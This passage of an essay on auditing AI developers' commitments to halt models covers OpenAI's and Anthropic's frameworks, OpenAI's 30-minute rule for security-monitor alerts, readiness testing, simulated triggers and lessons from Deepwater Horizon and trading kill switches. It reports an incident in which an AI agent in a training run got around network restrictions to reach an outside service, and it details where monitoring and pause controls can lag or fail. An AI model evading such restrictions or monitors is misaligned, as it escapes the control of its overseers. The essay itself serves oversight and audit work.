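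OpenAI's framework is also unclear about what ends the halt. Its table of thresholds says development stops until the company has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Taken literally, this means that writing them down is enough. Elsewhere, the framework requires models at this level to have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, so the safeguards must already be working. The auditor should ask which condition OpenAI applies before it lets work resume.

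"Sufficiently minimise" is a loose test. AI Lab Watch's critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, judged the 2025 version clearly better than the previous one, but complained that the parts on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". Without a stated standard, an auditor can check only that the right people made the judgement and wrote down their reasons.

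These gaps mattered in 2026, when OpenAI was developing a model called Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level in cybersecurity, and described stricter controls for the model's further development. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated it the first model to reach that level.

There are at least two ways to apply the halt to those dates. On the narrower reading, the halt did not apply in early August because OpenAI had not yet determined that Astra was Critical, and by the time it did, it had specified stronger safeguards. The August post partly supports this reading, because by then OpenAI required its strictest security safeguards for all work on Astra. On the wider reading, a developer that can't rule out the Critical level should act as though the model has reached it, so development should have stopped on 7 August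 and not resumed until the new standard existed. OpenAI did pause some training that month, but that doesn't establish that it paused everything the wider reading would cover.

The wording does not settle which reading is right, because the framework sets no standard of proof for deciding whether a model has reached a threshold. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex centered on a similar gap. To test the Astra case, an auditor would need three dated records: the Safety Advisory Group's determination, the document that specifies the Critical safeguards, and the log of Astra training runs between 7 August and 1 September.

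The auditor would also have to establish which text was in force. When OpenAI published the framework in April 2025, it had no Critical models and expected to update the document before it had one. In August 2026 it promised to "evolve" the framework, but its 1 September post still linked to the announcement of the 2025 version, which appears to be the latest one published. OpenAI therefore first applied the Critical level using wording it had expected to update by then.

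OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) has its own sections on responding to critical safety incidents and on who is responsible for managing risk, and the auditor should check that both frameworks give the same jobs to the same people. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post from November 2026, adds that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and from internal use to release.

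A requirement like this has a better default than a halt, because a model stays where it is until somebody approves the next step. It doesn't help with a danger that appears within a stage, for example while a model is still in training. It is also unclear who conducts the review. Under the 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group is responsible for assessing whether a deployment's safeguards are sufficient, but in the November post, the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. If "may" means that some decisions never reach the group, the leadership can now proceed without asking for its advice.

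### Anthropic's commitments that depend on competitors

Anthropic has replaced its old promise to pause with commitments for particular situations, two of which can require a delay. Both apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those past Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has a covered model, or will imminently have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. Anthropic will then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a covered model, or is about to have one, can make such an argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own measures are at least as good as theirs, as far as it can tell.

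There is a large gap between these two situations. Suppose one competitor has a highly capable model and poor safeguards. Neither commitment applies, because Anthropic isn't in the lead and not every competitor is careful. The gap is deliberate, since Anthropic dropped its old promise because of the prospect of a careless rival. A critic would reply that commercial pressure to cut corners is strongest when a rival is careless, and that the policy doesn't bind Anthropic to delay in that case. Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider" pausing in situations that these commitments don't cover, which an auditor can record as an intention but can't test as a control.

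These commitments are also less likely to apply because they require strong evidence. Suppose Anthropic has three competitors with highly capable models, and all three are careful. If Anthropic has a 70% chance of getting strong evidence about each one, independently of the others, its chance of getting it for all three is about 34% (0.7³). So about two times in three, the commitment wouldn't apply even though the situation it describes exists. Anthropic acknowledges that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its best judgement.

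OpenAI's policy also has a clause about competitors. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but it must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI's safeguards should therefore stay as they are when it doesn't know what a competitor is doing, whereas Anthropic's commitment to delay doesn't apply when Anthropic doesn't know. An auditor who checks only whether each policy mentions competitors could miss this difference.

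Competitors can also affect when Anthropic's delay ends. The delay that applies while Anthropic is in the lead lasts until the company has its strong argument or "no longer believe[s]" that it has a significant lead. A competitor's launch could therefore end the delay that same day, even if Anthropic's model were no safer. This would be a serious design fault to an auditor whose criterion is that a hazardous model should stay restricted until it is safe, but the design works as it should if the criterion is Anthropic's own reasoning about races between developers.

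Anthropic is clearer about who approves its decisions. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, have the final say on its periodic Risk Reports and the resulting plans. If an argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk already coming from other developers plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. The phrase "major role" is a weakness because the Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls about how to interpret the policy, and so may decide whether the officer's own decision needs higher approval. The auditor should ask to see any report that mentions competitors but went no higher than the chief executive.

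None of these steps has a deadline for stopping anything. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. It also promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, but that deadline doesn't cover any restriction on the model.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

The rule OpenAI described in August 2026 is narrower than these policies and much easier to test. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use progressively more computing power. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it issues a highest-priority alert and pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the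 alert is false.

The rule therefore has a condition, a time limit and a default, which is that the activity stops if the teams are still unsure after 30 minutes. Someone who wants to continue has to show that the alert is false, whereas under the example control, someone who wants to stop a model has to persuade others that the danger is real.

OpenAI's process for pausing still has weaknesses. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity, and the teams then have 30 minutes to judge it. That allows up to an hour, plus however long the activity went undetected. The pause also depends on people, since OpenAI "expects" the teams to act and describes no automatic cut-off.

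The post also doesn't explain what happens if the three teams disagree. Suppose the research team is sure that the alert is false and the security team isn't. Read literally, the rule requires a pause because the teams haven't reached a conclusive determination. But the research team may control the run and may not agree that a pause is required. The post doesn't specify who can restart the activity or what they would need to show first. The rule stops only the activity that triggered the alert, so other runs of the same model can continue unless they trigger their own alerts.

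OpenAI defines the monitoring's coverage by type of work, which makes it easier to audit. The monitoring applies to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models use tools, for models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Since 7 August it has also applied to every use of Astra with tools. An auditor could take a list of those workloads and check that each one was monitored, which isn't possible with a phrase such as "significantly more capable". The monitoring uses an estimated 20% of the computing power of the work it covers, which gives teams a reason to argue that their own workload is exempt.

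The example control could use the same default, requiring the deployment team to withdraw a model 24 hours after a score of 50% or more unless the safety lead has shown that the score is wrong. A full rerun takes 10 days, so the safety lead could dismiss the score in time only by finding a definite mistake in the existing run, such as a grading error. The model would almost always be withdrawn before a rerun finished, and the result would determine whether it was redeployed. Without a default, staff would probably rerun the test before acting, delaying the halt from day 13 to day 20 or later.

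That change would leave customers without the model for at least 10 days if the score turned out to be a false alarm. A 30-minute rule for security alerts is less disruptive because the teams can often check an alert quickly and resume. Developers would probably accept a default more readily if the test took hours instead of 10 days, which gives them another reason to speed it up.

### What reading the documents cannot show

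People may not do what a good rule requires. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report, describes an incident on 20 September 2026 in which an agent in an OpenAI training run got around network restrictions and reached an outside service. The monitoring system detected this after about 15 minutes and a human reviewer began work 3 minutes later, but the run stopped only after about two and a half hours.

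It is unclear whether the 30-minute rule covered that run. If it did, the teams had until about 45 minutes after the breach to show that the alert was false, and the pause came more than an hour and a half late. Detection and reporting were quick, but the delay came between the review and the stop. OpenAI responded by revising its procedures for stepping in. The August post described a deadline and a default for that step, so an auditor who had read it in advance would have had no reason to predict the delay.

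Published texts also leave out much of what an internal auditor can obtain. OpenAI may have an internal procedure that identifies who restarts a paused run, and Anthropic may have written guidance on what counts as a major role. An outside reader should record such points as not public rather than missing. It is also a mistake to assume that a clear public commitment has a working procedure behind it. In the invented case, the public rule required a stop within 72 hours, but under the internal papers no stop was possible before Wednesday.

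A walkthrough also covers only the cases the auditor thinks of. The invented score arrived on a Friday evening, which exposed the conflict with the notice period for committee meetings. If it had arrived on a Monday morning, the committee could have met by Thursday, and the auditor might have missed the conflict. Auditors can reduce this problem by choosing awkward cases, such as a score of exactly 50%, a safety lead who is also requesting the release, or a model that a cloud partner hosts on its own machines.

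Finally, a design test gives no evidence about how decision-makers behave under pressure, and a developer's documents may not require it to collect any. In 2025, OpenAI changed its framework to "deprioritize safety drills" in favour of continuous red-teaming, in which testers attack its safeguards to find weaknesses. Red-teaming can show whether an attacker gets past a safeguard, but not whether the chief executive would approve a halt under pressure.

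## Testing whether the means to act are in place

An auditor testing a control's design assumes that people with the right authority and competence will operate it, so the control can pass even if everyone responsible for it has left the company. In a readiness test, the auditor checks whether the people, access rights, tools and spare capacity that the control needs are in place today.

Good documents are weak evidence of readiness. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a US credit-reporting company. In 2017 it had risk registers and incident-handling policies, but attackers exploited known software flaws it had left unpatched.

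Some means are essential to a halt, while others only make it less disruptive. Stopping a model requires permission in the serving system, the software that runs the model and returns its answers to customers. A developer can stop a model without having a replacement, but its customers then lose the service, and managers have a much stronger reason to delay the halt. An auditor should therefore report a missing permission as a break in the control, and a missing replacement as a reason someone may refuse the halt.

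### What a halt needs

| What the halt needs | Evidence the auditor takes | How long the evidence lasts |
|---|---|---|
| A named deputy for each decision-maker | Written appointments, compared with the current staff list and leave calendar | Until someone moves or leaves, and at most 3 months |
| A contact list | A test call to every number, including some at night | 1 month |
| Permission to stop serving or training | Each holder logs in and stops a test copy | 1 month |
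| A fallback model | Its score on the hazardous-capability test, and a trial in the current serving system | Until the test or the serving system changes |
| Capacity to run the fallback | A load test at the busiest hour's traffic | 1 month if traffic is growing quickly |
| Saved training states | A restart from a recent one on spare machines | Until the training software changes or a new run begins |
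| Contracts that allow withdrawal | Signed contracts with the largest customers, and all contracts with special terms | Until a renewal or a new large customer, and at most a year |
| A budget for the delay | An approved plan that gives an amount and a length of time | Until the next budget or launch plan |

These periods are estimates based on how quickly each item tends to change, and no auditing standard sets them. A fast-growing developer should shorten them.

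The auditor should watch each permission holder use the permission, because an access list can correctly show who has a permission even if it doesn't work. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 2* (2014) describes how a shortcut in testing can hide a fault. Before the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, technicians tested a critical alarm by pushing up its float with a metal rod instead of raising the liquid that was supposed to lift it. This hid a defect in the float, and the alarm did not sound on the day of the accident.

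Auditors need to test the fallback model separately. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which is no longer in force, Anthropic promised to replace a withdrawn model with one below the capability threshold. The obvious fallback is usually the previous model, which may be only slightly less capable and so may also be above the threshold. It may also no longer run if engineers have rebuilt the serving system since the developer last offered the model.

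An auditor testing the fallback's capacity should ask which machines the developer counted. Withdrawing a model frees the machines that were running it, and the fallback may be able to use them. But engineers need time to load the fallback onto them, and an older model may run more slowly on newer hardware.

A training run can resume only from a saved state, usually called a checkpoint. To continue the run exactly, the checkpoint must include the training software's internal settings and its position in the training data, as well as the model's weights. Only a restart is convincing evidence that a checkpoint works. With working checkpoints saved every six hours, an unplanned stop loses three hours of work on average and six at worst. If nobody has ever restarted from one, staff may fear losing weeks of work and argue against a pause.

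Backups can also make it harder to delete a model. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy provided for deleting a model's weights if the company could not secure them adequately. An auditor testing whether the company is ready to do this needs a list of every copy, including those staff saved to restart training.

Customer contracts can also conflict with a halt. If the developer has promised customers 90 days' notice before retiring a model, stopping it within 72 hours would breach the contract. A guarantee of 99.9% availability allows only about 43 minutes of interruption in a 30-day month. The developer can solve this by adding a clause that permits withdrawal for safety reasons, but it has to do so before a halt is needed. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy made the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for reviewing major contracts for consistency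 with the policy, so an auditor could have asked to see those reviews. If a cloud partner hosts the model, the auditor also needs the name of someone there who can switch it off, and should call that person.

A pause needs a budget, which is easy to overlook because stopping seems to cost nothing. For a training run on machines that cost $1 million a day, a two-week pause would cost $14 million before lost sales. If nobody has budgeted for this, the safety lead has to request the money along with the pause. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to warn internal stakeholders that training might have to pause. An auditor could look for evidence of such warnings in launch schedules, which should include some spare time.

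### How readiness decays

Evidence about readiness goes out of date faster than evidence about design. Gomez and colleagues expect governance audits to stay relevant longest, because companies seldom change who has authority to decide what. Companies probably do seldom change the job titles named in a rule, but the people who hold those jobs change more often, and a halt depends on them.

Suppose six people have permission to stop a model, and each has a 20% chance of leaving in any given year, independently of the others. After three months, the chance that all six are still there is about 72% (0.8^1.5). After a year it is about 26% (0.8^6). An auditor who checks the list of permitted people once a year should expect to find it wrong most of the time.

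People also change teams within a company, and a growing company creates new teams that take over old systems. Gomez and colleagues note that Anthropic doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025, and warn that restructuring on this scale can lead staff to deviate from established processes long before the next scheduled audit.

Security teams often remove access rights that nobody has used for a few months, which is a sensible way to limit what an intruder could do with a stolen account. But this will gradually remove the permissions for a dormant control, because nobody uses them. The people affected may not notice until they try to stop a model. A monthly login on a test copy would keep the permissions in use and reveal any that had already been removed.

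Because these changes don't follow a calendar, the developer should also retest after particular events:

- After a reorganisation, or when a named person leaves, it should retest the deputies, the contact list and the permissions.
- After a change of serving system or cloud partner, it should retest everything needed to stop the model and start the fallback.
- When it introduces a new class of model, it should retest the fallback and its capacity, since the new model may need different machines and customers may rely on abilities that the old one lacks.
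- After a jump in traffic or a large new contract, it should retest the capacity and check the contract terms.
- After a safety incident or an unexpected gain in capability, it should retest the whole list, because a demand may be close.
- After repairing a fault found in an earlier test, it should repeat that test and any others that the fault could have affected.

A formal audit would be too slow for most of these retests. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, so about three would appear between annual audits. The quick, limited review they suggest for emerging risks takes six to eight weeks, or about 40% to 50% of the time between releases. The staff who run the control should do the retests, which may take only a few hours. The auditor can then check that the retests happened after each event and repeat some of them.

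### The Deepwater Horizon blowout preventer

Investigators have documented how a safety system can decay when nobody tests it. In April 2010, oil and gas surged up a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico from Deepwater Horizon, a rig owned by its contractor Transocean. The explosions and fire killed 11 people, and the well leaked for 87 days, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Board Approves Final Report Finding Deepwater Horizon Blowout Preventer Failed* (2014).

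The rig had a blowout preventer on the sea floor, a stack of devices for sealing the well. One device, the blind shear ram, had blades that could cut through the drill pipe and close the well. If the ram lost power, communications and hydraulic pressure from the rig, an automatic system called the deadman was supposed to close it. Two control units, the blue pod and the yellow pod, could each do this alone, so the system should still have worked if either one failed.

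Both pods had latent faults. In the blue pod, faulty wiring probably gave a false signal that the rig's power and communications had failed. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board believes that the pod then began monitoring for a loss of hydraulic pressure and drained its 27-volt battery before the day of the accident. Engineers measured the battery at 7.61 volts in July 2010, according to the Chief Counsel's report (2011) of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling. BP's tests suggested that the pod needed at least 14 volts. Transocean argued that the battery had run down after the explosion, but the Chemical Safety Board rejects this.

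In the yellow pod, a valve needed to close the ram had two coils, either of which could open it. The coils were miswired and worked against each other, so the valve stayed shut when both were on. But the battery for one coil was also failing and probably didn't work in the cold water, which would have let the other coil open the valve alone. The Board therefore concluded that the yellow pod probably did activate the ram on the night of the accident.

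Replacing the weak battery could therefore also have disabled the yellow pod. A crew that fixed only one of the faults and recorded the repair as an improvement would have made the system worse. The same thing could happen at an AI developer if a deployment engineer's own access has lapsed but the team still uses a departed colleague's account. If the security team closes that account, the engineer can no longer stop the model.

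The crew and the companies had tested some parts of the blowout preventer, but the tests mostly covered what they needed for daily drilling:

| What had to work | What they had done | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the ram at high pressure, as the deadman would | Weekly tests that could use the low-pressure function | US rules did not require a test of the high-pressure function |
| The deadman sequence | The crew powered and tested both pods at the surface in February 2010 | Transocean's handbook called for a surface test of the deadman, but the available evidence suggests nobody ran one before deployment |
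| The yellow pod's valve | Investigators found no record of any test | A test with both coils on, as the published procedures required, would have exposed the wiring |
| The batteries | An assessment in April 2010 reported new batteries in all the pods | Transocean's own records suggest that one pod's batteries were two and a half years old, and the crew couldn't monitor them on the sea floor |
| Cutting the pipe | The ram had cut a 6⅝-inch pipe once, in 2003 | BP and Transocean had no documented assessment of the risk of using pipe beyond the manufacturer's limits |

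The manufacturer recommended replacing the batteries in the blowout preventer's control pods at least once a year. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling found gaps of one to three years in the records, and in 2007 the crew had found every battery in one pod dead. The Commission could not fully check the history because Transocean destroyed its test records at the end of each well. A government inspection on 1 April 2010, 19 days before the blowout, found no violations. Yet the main parts of the blowout preventer had last been certified almost ten years earlier, and industry practice called for disassembly and inspection every three to five years.

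Testing the whole system at once might not have found the faults either. After the accident, the industry adopted a test in which the crew cuts off power and hydraulic pressure and checks whether the deadman works. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board objects that the system can pass with only one working pod, so the test can miss a failed one. The manufacturer's factory test is better because it separately checks each of the four electronic modules, two in each pod. An auditor should likewise test each of the six people who have permission to stop a model, because a drill that succeeds when one of them presses the button gives no evidence about the other five.

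The batteries' voltage could also look normal until they had to supply current, and investigators did not confirm that the yellow pod's battery had failed until they tested it under a realistic load. Similarly, seeing a fallback model answer a few test questions gives the auditor little reason to expect that it could handle the busiest hour of the week.

However, the latent faults probably did not decide the outcome. According to the Board, closing another part of the blowout preventer created a pressure difference that bent the drill pipe off-centre, so the ram punctured the pipe instead of cutting it cleanly. The Board accepts that it can't fully rule out some other explanations. If its account is right, a perfect readiness test would have found the bad wiring and the flat batteries, but the well would still have leaked. The case is good evidence that faults build up in untested emergency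 systems, but not that testing would have prevented this spill.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The deadman was supposed to work without a human decision, but most promises to halt AI development depend on someone giving an order, so the rig's crew are a closer comparison. Joseph Keith, who monitored the well's data, was worried that the crew was moving so much drilling fluid that he couldn't track it properly. According to the federal investigation report published by BSEE, the US offshore safety regulator, he said he never ordered the work to stop because he "just didn't think of it at the time". A readiness test could have confirmed that he was at his post and knew how to stop the work, but not that he would think to do it.

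Under a Norwegian industry guideline, the basic sealing functions of a blowout preventer should fail less than once in 100 uses, counting only from the moment someone presses the button. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board notes that even this standard is hard to meet once the person pressing the button is included. An auditor's finding that a control is ready has a similar limit, because it covers only what happens after somebody decides to act.

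People at an AI developer may also have reasons to let a control decay. For example, a sales manager may want to give the fallback's machines to a paying customer. A surprise test is therefore more useful at an AI developer than it would be for a battery.

Other differences make the developer's position easier. The rig's crew could not change a battery under 5,000 feet of water, but an administrator at an AI developer can restore a lapsed permission in minutes. One lapsed permission may not matter much if the deadline is 72 hours, but it could make the pause late under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alerts. Staff can also stop a test copy of a model as often as they like, whereas the drilling industry doesn't regularly test cutting pipe because it can damage the ram.

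### The example control

Suppose the developer has fixed the faults the auditor found in the design of its halt rule. It has named the person who orders the stop and a deputy, the board's safety committee can now meet the same day, and staff withdraw a model by default after 24 hours. If the objective is to withdraw hazardous models from the public quickly, the design now passes.

The auditor then tests whether the people with permission to stop serving the model can do so. The access list names six people, but staff records show that two of them have left the company. The auditor asks the other four to log in and stop a test copy, and one finds that their access has lapsed, so only three of the six can act.

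If each person is available at short notice 70% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that nobody is available is 0.07% with six people and 2.7% with three. The second figure would be higher if the remaining three worked on the same team and went to the same meetings. With 24 hours to act, the developer would very probably still reach one of them, so the shortage might not cause a missed deadline this month. But if the lapsed access ended because nobody had used it, the other three will probably lose theirs too. The auditor should also check whether the two former employees' accounts still work, since anyone who can stop a model may also be able to restart it.

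The load test shows that the fallback model can handle 60% of requests at peak traffic, even with the machines freed by withdrawing the other model. The remaining 40% would fail, and the developer has no document that determines which customers to serve first. If average traffic is 70% of the peak, the fallback can handle about 86% of requests in an average hour.

The fallback may not be safe to use either. It scored 38% when tested without tools. Until staff rerun the test with tools, the auditor can't rule out that the developer would have to withdraw the fallback too.

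The auditor would report that the design is adequate but the control is not ready. The 60% figure doesn't breach the rule, which requires a stop but not a fallback. However, it means that whoever orders the stop would cut off paying customers with no agreed plan for choosing them. The developer can replace the missing permission holders in an afternoon and rerun the fallback's test in 10 days. Buying more capacity may take months, and until then the developer should at least decide which customers would lose service first.

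## Simulating the trigger in the real reporting path

Even if staff can stop a model, a dangerous test score might not reach anyone able to order the stop. An auditor can check this with a simulated trigger, sending an artificial signal, such as an invented score of 55%, through the channel a real one would use and timing each step of the response. For a control that has never been triggered, this is the closest substitute for the past operations an auditor would normally sample.

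### How to run the test

Most of the work comes before the test begins. The auditor and the developer agree where the signal will enter, what will actually stop at the end, and who will know about the test. At least two people have to know: a controller who runs the test and can end it at any moment, and someone in the deployment team who makes sure the stop order goes to the intended machines. A senior person also has to approve the test, because staff will be acting on false information. The chair of the board's safety committee could approve a year's tests in advance without learning the dates.

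The people who have to notice and report the score should not know that it is artificial. Whether to tell the committee is harder to decide, because members who believe that customers are using a hazardous model may call a lawyer, a regulator or a large customer within minutes. One compromise is to wait until a member acknowledges the message, then tell the committee that the score is artificial and ask it to carry on. The auditor then gets good evidence about reporting but weaker evidence about the committee's decision.

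The auditor should write down the pass criteria before the test. "Tell the committee within 24 hours" could mean that someone sent a message in that time or that a member read it. An auditor who chooses between these after seeing the times will be tempted to choose the one that passes. The plan also needs abort conditions:

- a real score of 50% or more arrives, or a security incident begins
- somebody is about to tell an outsider about the artificial score
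- somebody is about to stop more of the live service than the plan allows
- the test runs past a fixed limit, such as 96 hours.

During the run, the controller takes times from system records where possible, because people don't reliably remember when they read an email. The useful times are when the score appeared, when each message was sent and opened, when the order came, and when the model answered its last request. The intervals between them are more useful than the total time because they show where the delay was.

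After the test, staff remove the artificial score from the register and from any report that copied it, restart whatever they stopped, and reverse any settings they changed. Someone else should check their work. The controller should then send one more harmless signal, because a filter set up for the test could also block a real alert.

The auditor keeps the approved plan, the list of people who knew about the simulation, the signal, the logs and messages, and the record of the restoration. Another auditor should be able to recalculate every interval from these records.

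### Where the signal enters

The later the signal enters, the cheaper the test is and the less of the control it covers.

| Entry point | What the auditor does | What the test covers | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test result | Puts a score of 55% into the results file for a model that is due for a result | Noticing the score, both reports, the decision and the stop | Whether staff test every model they should, and whether a hazardous model would really score 50% or more |
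| The alert | Sends the safety lead a message that a model has passed 50% | The lead's response, the report to the committee, the decision and the stop | All of the above, and whether anybody would have noticed the score |
| The committee's inbox | Sends the committee the notice that the safety lead would send | Whether a member reads it, the decision and the stop | All of the above, and whether the safety lead would have passed it on |

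In the example control, the auditor should start the simulation with the test result. Nobody knows yet what staff do with a score above the threshold, and starting with an alert would skip that step.

The auditor can also test an earlier step by giving the grading software 100 prepared answers, 55 of them correct. This would expose a grading error that turned a high score into a low one. But no artificial score can reveal that staff never tested a model, such as the ninth model in the example.

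Starting the test with a simulated alert is better when the weakest step is likely to come after the alert. In the OpenAI incident of 20 September 2026, most of the delay came between the human review and the stop, which a simulated alert would have tested. To test the detectors as well, OpenAI could have an agent in a contained run attempt something forbidden but harmless, such as contacting an outside address that OpenAI's security team controls.

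Starting the test at the committee's inbox is useful when the auditor needs to repeat it, because it takes little preparation. The auditor can try it on a holiday or late at night, and can use it to check a repair without running the whole chain again.

### How much to stop

The stop order that the test produces can go to a test copy, part of the live service, or all of it.

| | Cost | Risk | Realism |
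|---|---|---|---|
| Test copy | Staff time and a few machines | Very low, unless the order reaches the live service by mistake | Tests the order and the commands, but on a system that may differ from the live one |
| Partial halt, for example 5% of customers | Some customers get a different model for an hour | Moderate, because the change could spread or be hard to reverse | Tests live permissions and real customer traffic, but not a stop across every region or the fallback under full load |
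| Full halt | Failed requests, complaints and possibly contract penalties | High, because the service may not restart properly | Tests the whole action, including the fallback's capacity |

In the example, the fallback model can handle at most 60% of peak traffic. It could easily take on 5% of customers, but it would run short of capacity in a full halt at the busiest time. If traffic at night falls below that 60%, the fallback could carry all of it, and customers would notice only that the answers came from an older model. Testing at night keeps the disruption acceptable, but the auditor learns nothing about a halt at midday.

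A one-hour pause in a training run costs about $42,000 on machines that cost $1 million a day. If staff pause just after the software has saved a working checkpoint, they also avoid losing any training progress.

It makes sense to begin with the copy and move to the live service only after the copy has stopped and restarted cleanly. A developer can also get some evidence about full halts with little extra work when it retires an old model. It has to withdraw the model from every customer anyway, and staff can do this with the commands and permissions that the halt would use. This tests whether the commands reach every machine, but not whether the fallback can take over suddenly, because customers get months of warning before a retirement.

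### Trading firms, stock exchanges and hotlines

Financial regulators have required tests of emergency stops for years. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. Every year, firms must test that their trading systems and controls, including the kill functionality, can withstand heavy order flows or market stress. These must include tests at twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months.

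These stress tests must not affect the firm's live trading system, so the firm tests the kill function on something like a copy. The Commission also requires firms to review and test their continuity arrangements every year, including those for shutting an algorithm down. Firms must periodically test their real communication channels too, including out of hours, so that people with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency.

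AI developers could copy both this division and the doubled load. A test copy with no users is easy to stop. Replaying twice the busiest hour's traffic through it would show whether the stop command still works when the system is overloaded.

The firm's risk managers must write up the yearly assessment, its internal auditors, if it has any, must audit it, and senior managers must approve it. The regulation remains in force in the UK, where the regulator's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (FCA, 2025) examined ten firms' latest assessments. Most firms understood their duties, but some kept poor records of the tests that check their algorithms against an exchange's systems, and some hadn't documented who owned the controls that block bad orders. The review doesn't report whether firms test the kill function. *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (FCA, 2025), a later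 reply to an information request, confirms that the regulator used attestations, which are formal statements by the firm, to secure improvements at two firms. An attestation is closer to inquiry than to a test, so an auditor would want to see the logs behind it.

In its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, treats a change to kill-switch logic as a good reason to retest an algorithm. It also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. The same could happen to an AI developer whose engineers alter the serving system a little every week. In a 2024 review, ESMA found that most trading firms had controls on individual orders, but that their practices often differed and were not always robust.

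US stock exchanges test a different kind of halt. Trading across the market stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% or 13% from the previous day's close before 3:25 p.m., and for the rest of the day if it falls 20%. The SEC (2018), the US securities regulator, approved a New York Stock Exchange rule that made tests of these circuit breakers compulsory for certain members. According to the SEC (2021), designated firms must take part at least once a year. Other exchanges impose similar duties, as in MIAX Pearl Equities' *Market Wide Circuit Breaker Testing and Member Designation Standards* (2025).

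The exchanges can use their main sites for these tests because the market closes at weekends. In *Testing Opportunity for Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Mechanism* (2026), NYSE Regulation announced a test for the morning of Saturday 11 April, which the exchanges would join from their primary data sites. Afterwards, members had to attest to receiving and processing the halt messages, the resume messages and the related market data, and to sending orders as usual after a halt. Testing the restart as well as the stop is good practice, and AI developers' promises often leave out the restart.

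The April test also had gaps that an auditor should look for in other tests. It covered only the two shorter halts and left out the most drastic one, which closes the market for the day. Everyone knew the date in advance, so it could test machines and messages but not whether people would notice an unexpected alarm. Members attested that they "are able to or have attempted to" carry out the four steps, a statement that a firm that tried and failed could truthfully sign.

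The SEC has dealt with part of that last problem. In 2021, it questioned a version of the New York Stock Exchange's testing rule that didn't require the exchange itself to take part. The version it approved in its *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022) requires the exchange to participate. Members must also tell the exchange if they can't process a test message, and the exchange must keep those reports. An auditor should ask for the equivalent at an AI developer, where the team that sends the signal may also have a faulty link to test. Even so, a few options kept trading briefly after real halts in 2020, so a yearly test doesn't guarantee that every part will stop.

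A company's hotline for reporting misconduct is closer to the reporting links in the example. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) guides prosecutors in deciding how to treat a company under investigation. Its questions include whether anyone has used the hotline, whether the company applies timing metrics to its investigations, and whether it periodically tests the hotline, "for example by tracking a report from start to finish". Prosecutors do not treat the questions as a checklist or formula, so the guide does not create a legal duty to run such tests.

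A company can answer the last question by following a real report or, if nobody has ever called the hotline, an artificial one. The Department also has prosecutors ask whether employees know about the hotline and feel comfortable using it. An artificial report can't test this, because the person who files it has nothing to fear. Similarly, an artificial score can't show whether an employee would report a real one that threatened a launch they had worked on for a year.

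### Problems with false alarms

Staff may realise the alarm is a test and respond faster and more carefully than they otherwise would. Small details can reveal it, such as a score for a model that nobody has finished training. The auditor can attach the simulated score to a model whose result is due that day, tell few people about the test, and ask everyone afterwards whether and when they suspected it. If somebody guessed at hour 2, the response times after that are much weaker evidence of how staff would handle a real alarm.

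Staff who feel that the auditor has tricked them with a secret test may also trust the next message less. Announcing that tests will happen during the year, without giving the dates, avoids most of the resentment, but it also gives staff a reason to suspect that every alarm is a test. If the developer runs four tests a year and a real trigger occurs once in ten years, 40 of the 41 alarms in that decade are tests, so an employee who assumes that an alarm is a test will be right about 98% of the time.

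That employee is also the person most likely to miss a real alarm. The risk is higher while a test is in progress, since staff may mistake a real score of 53% for part of the exercise. The best protection is a rule that staff treat every alarm as real until the controller confirms otherwise. The controller should record a unique code for each artificial signal beforehand, and nobody should be able to close an alarm as a test without matching that code. The controller also watches the real results throughout and ends the test if one reaches the threshold.

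This doesn't remove the problem, because staff can follow the rule and still hurry less than they would if they were frightened. Fewer tests would help but would also give faults longer to develop. I expect most developers are far from the point where extra tests do more harm than good, since many of these controls have never been tested. However, nobody seems to have measured where that point is for this kind of alarm.

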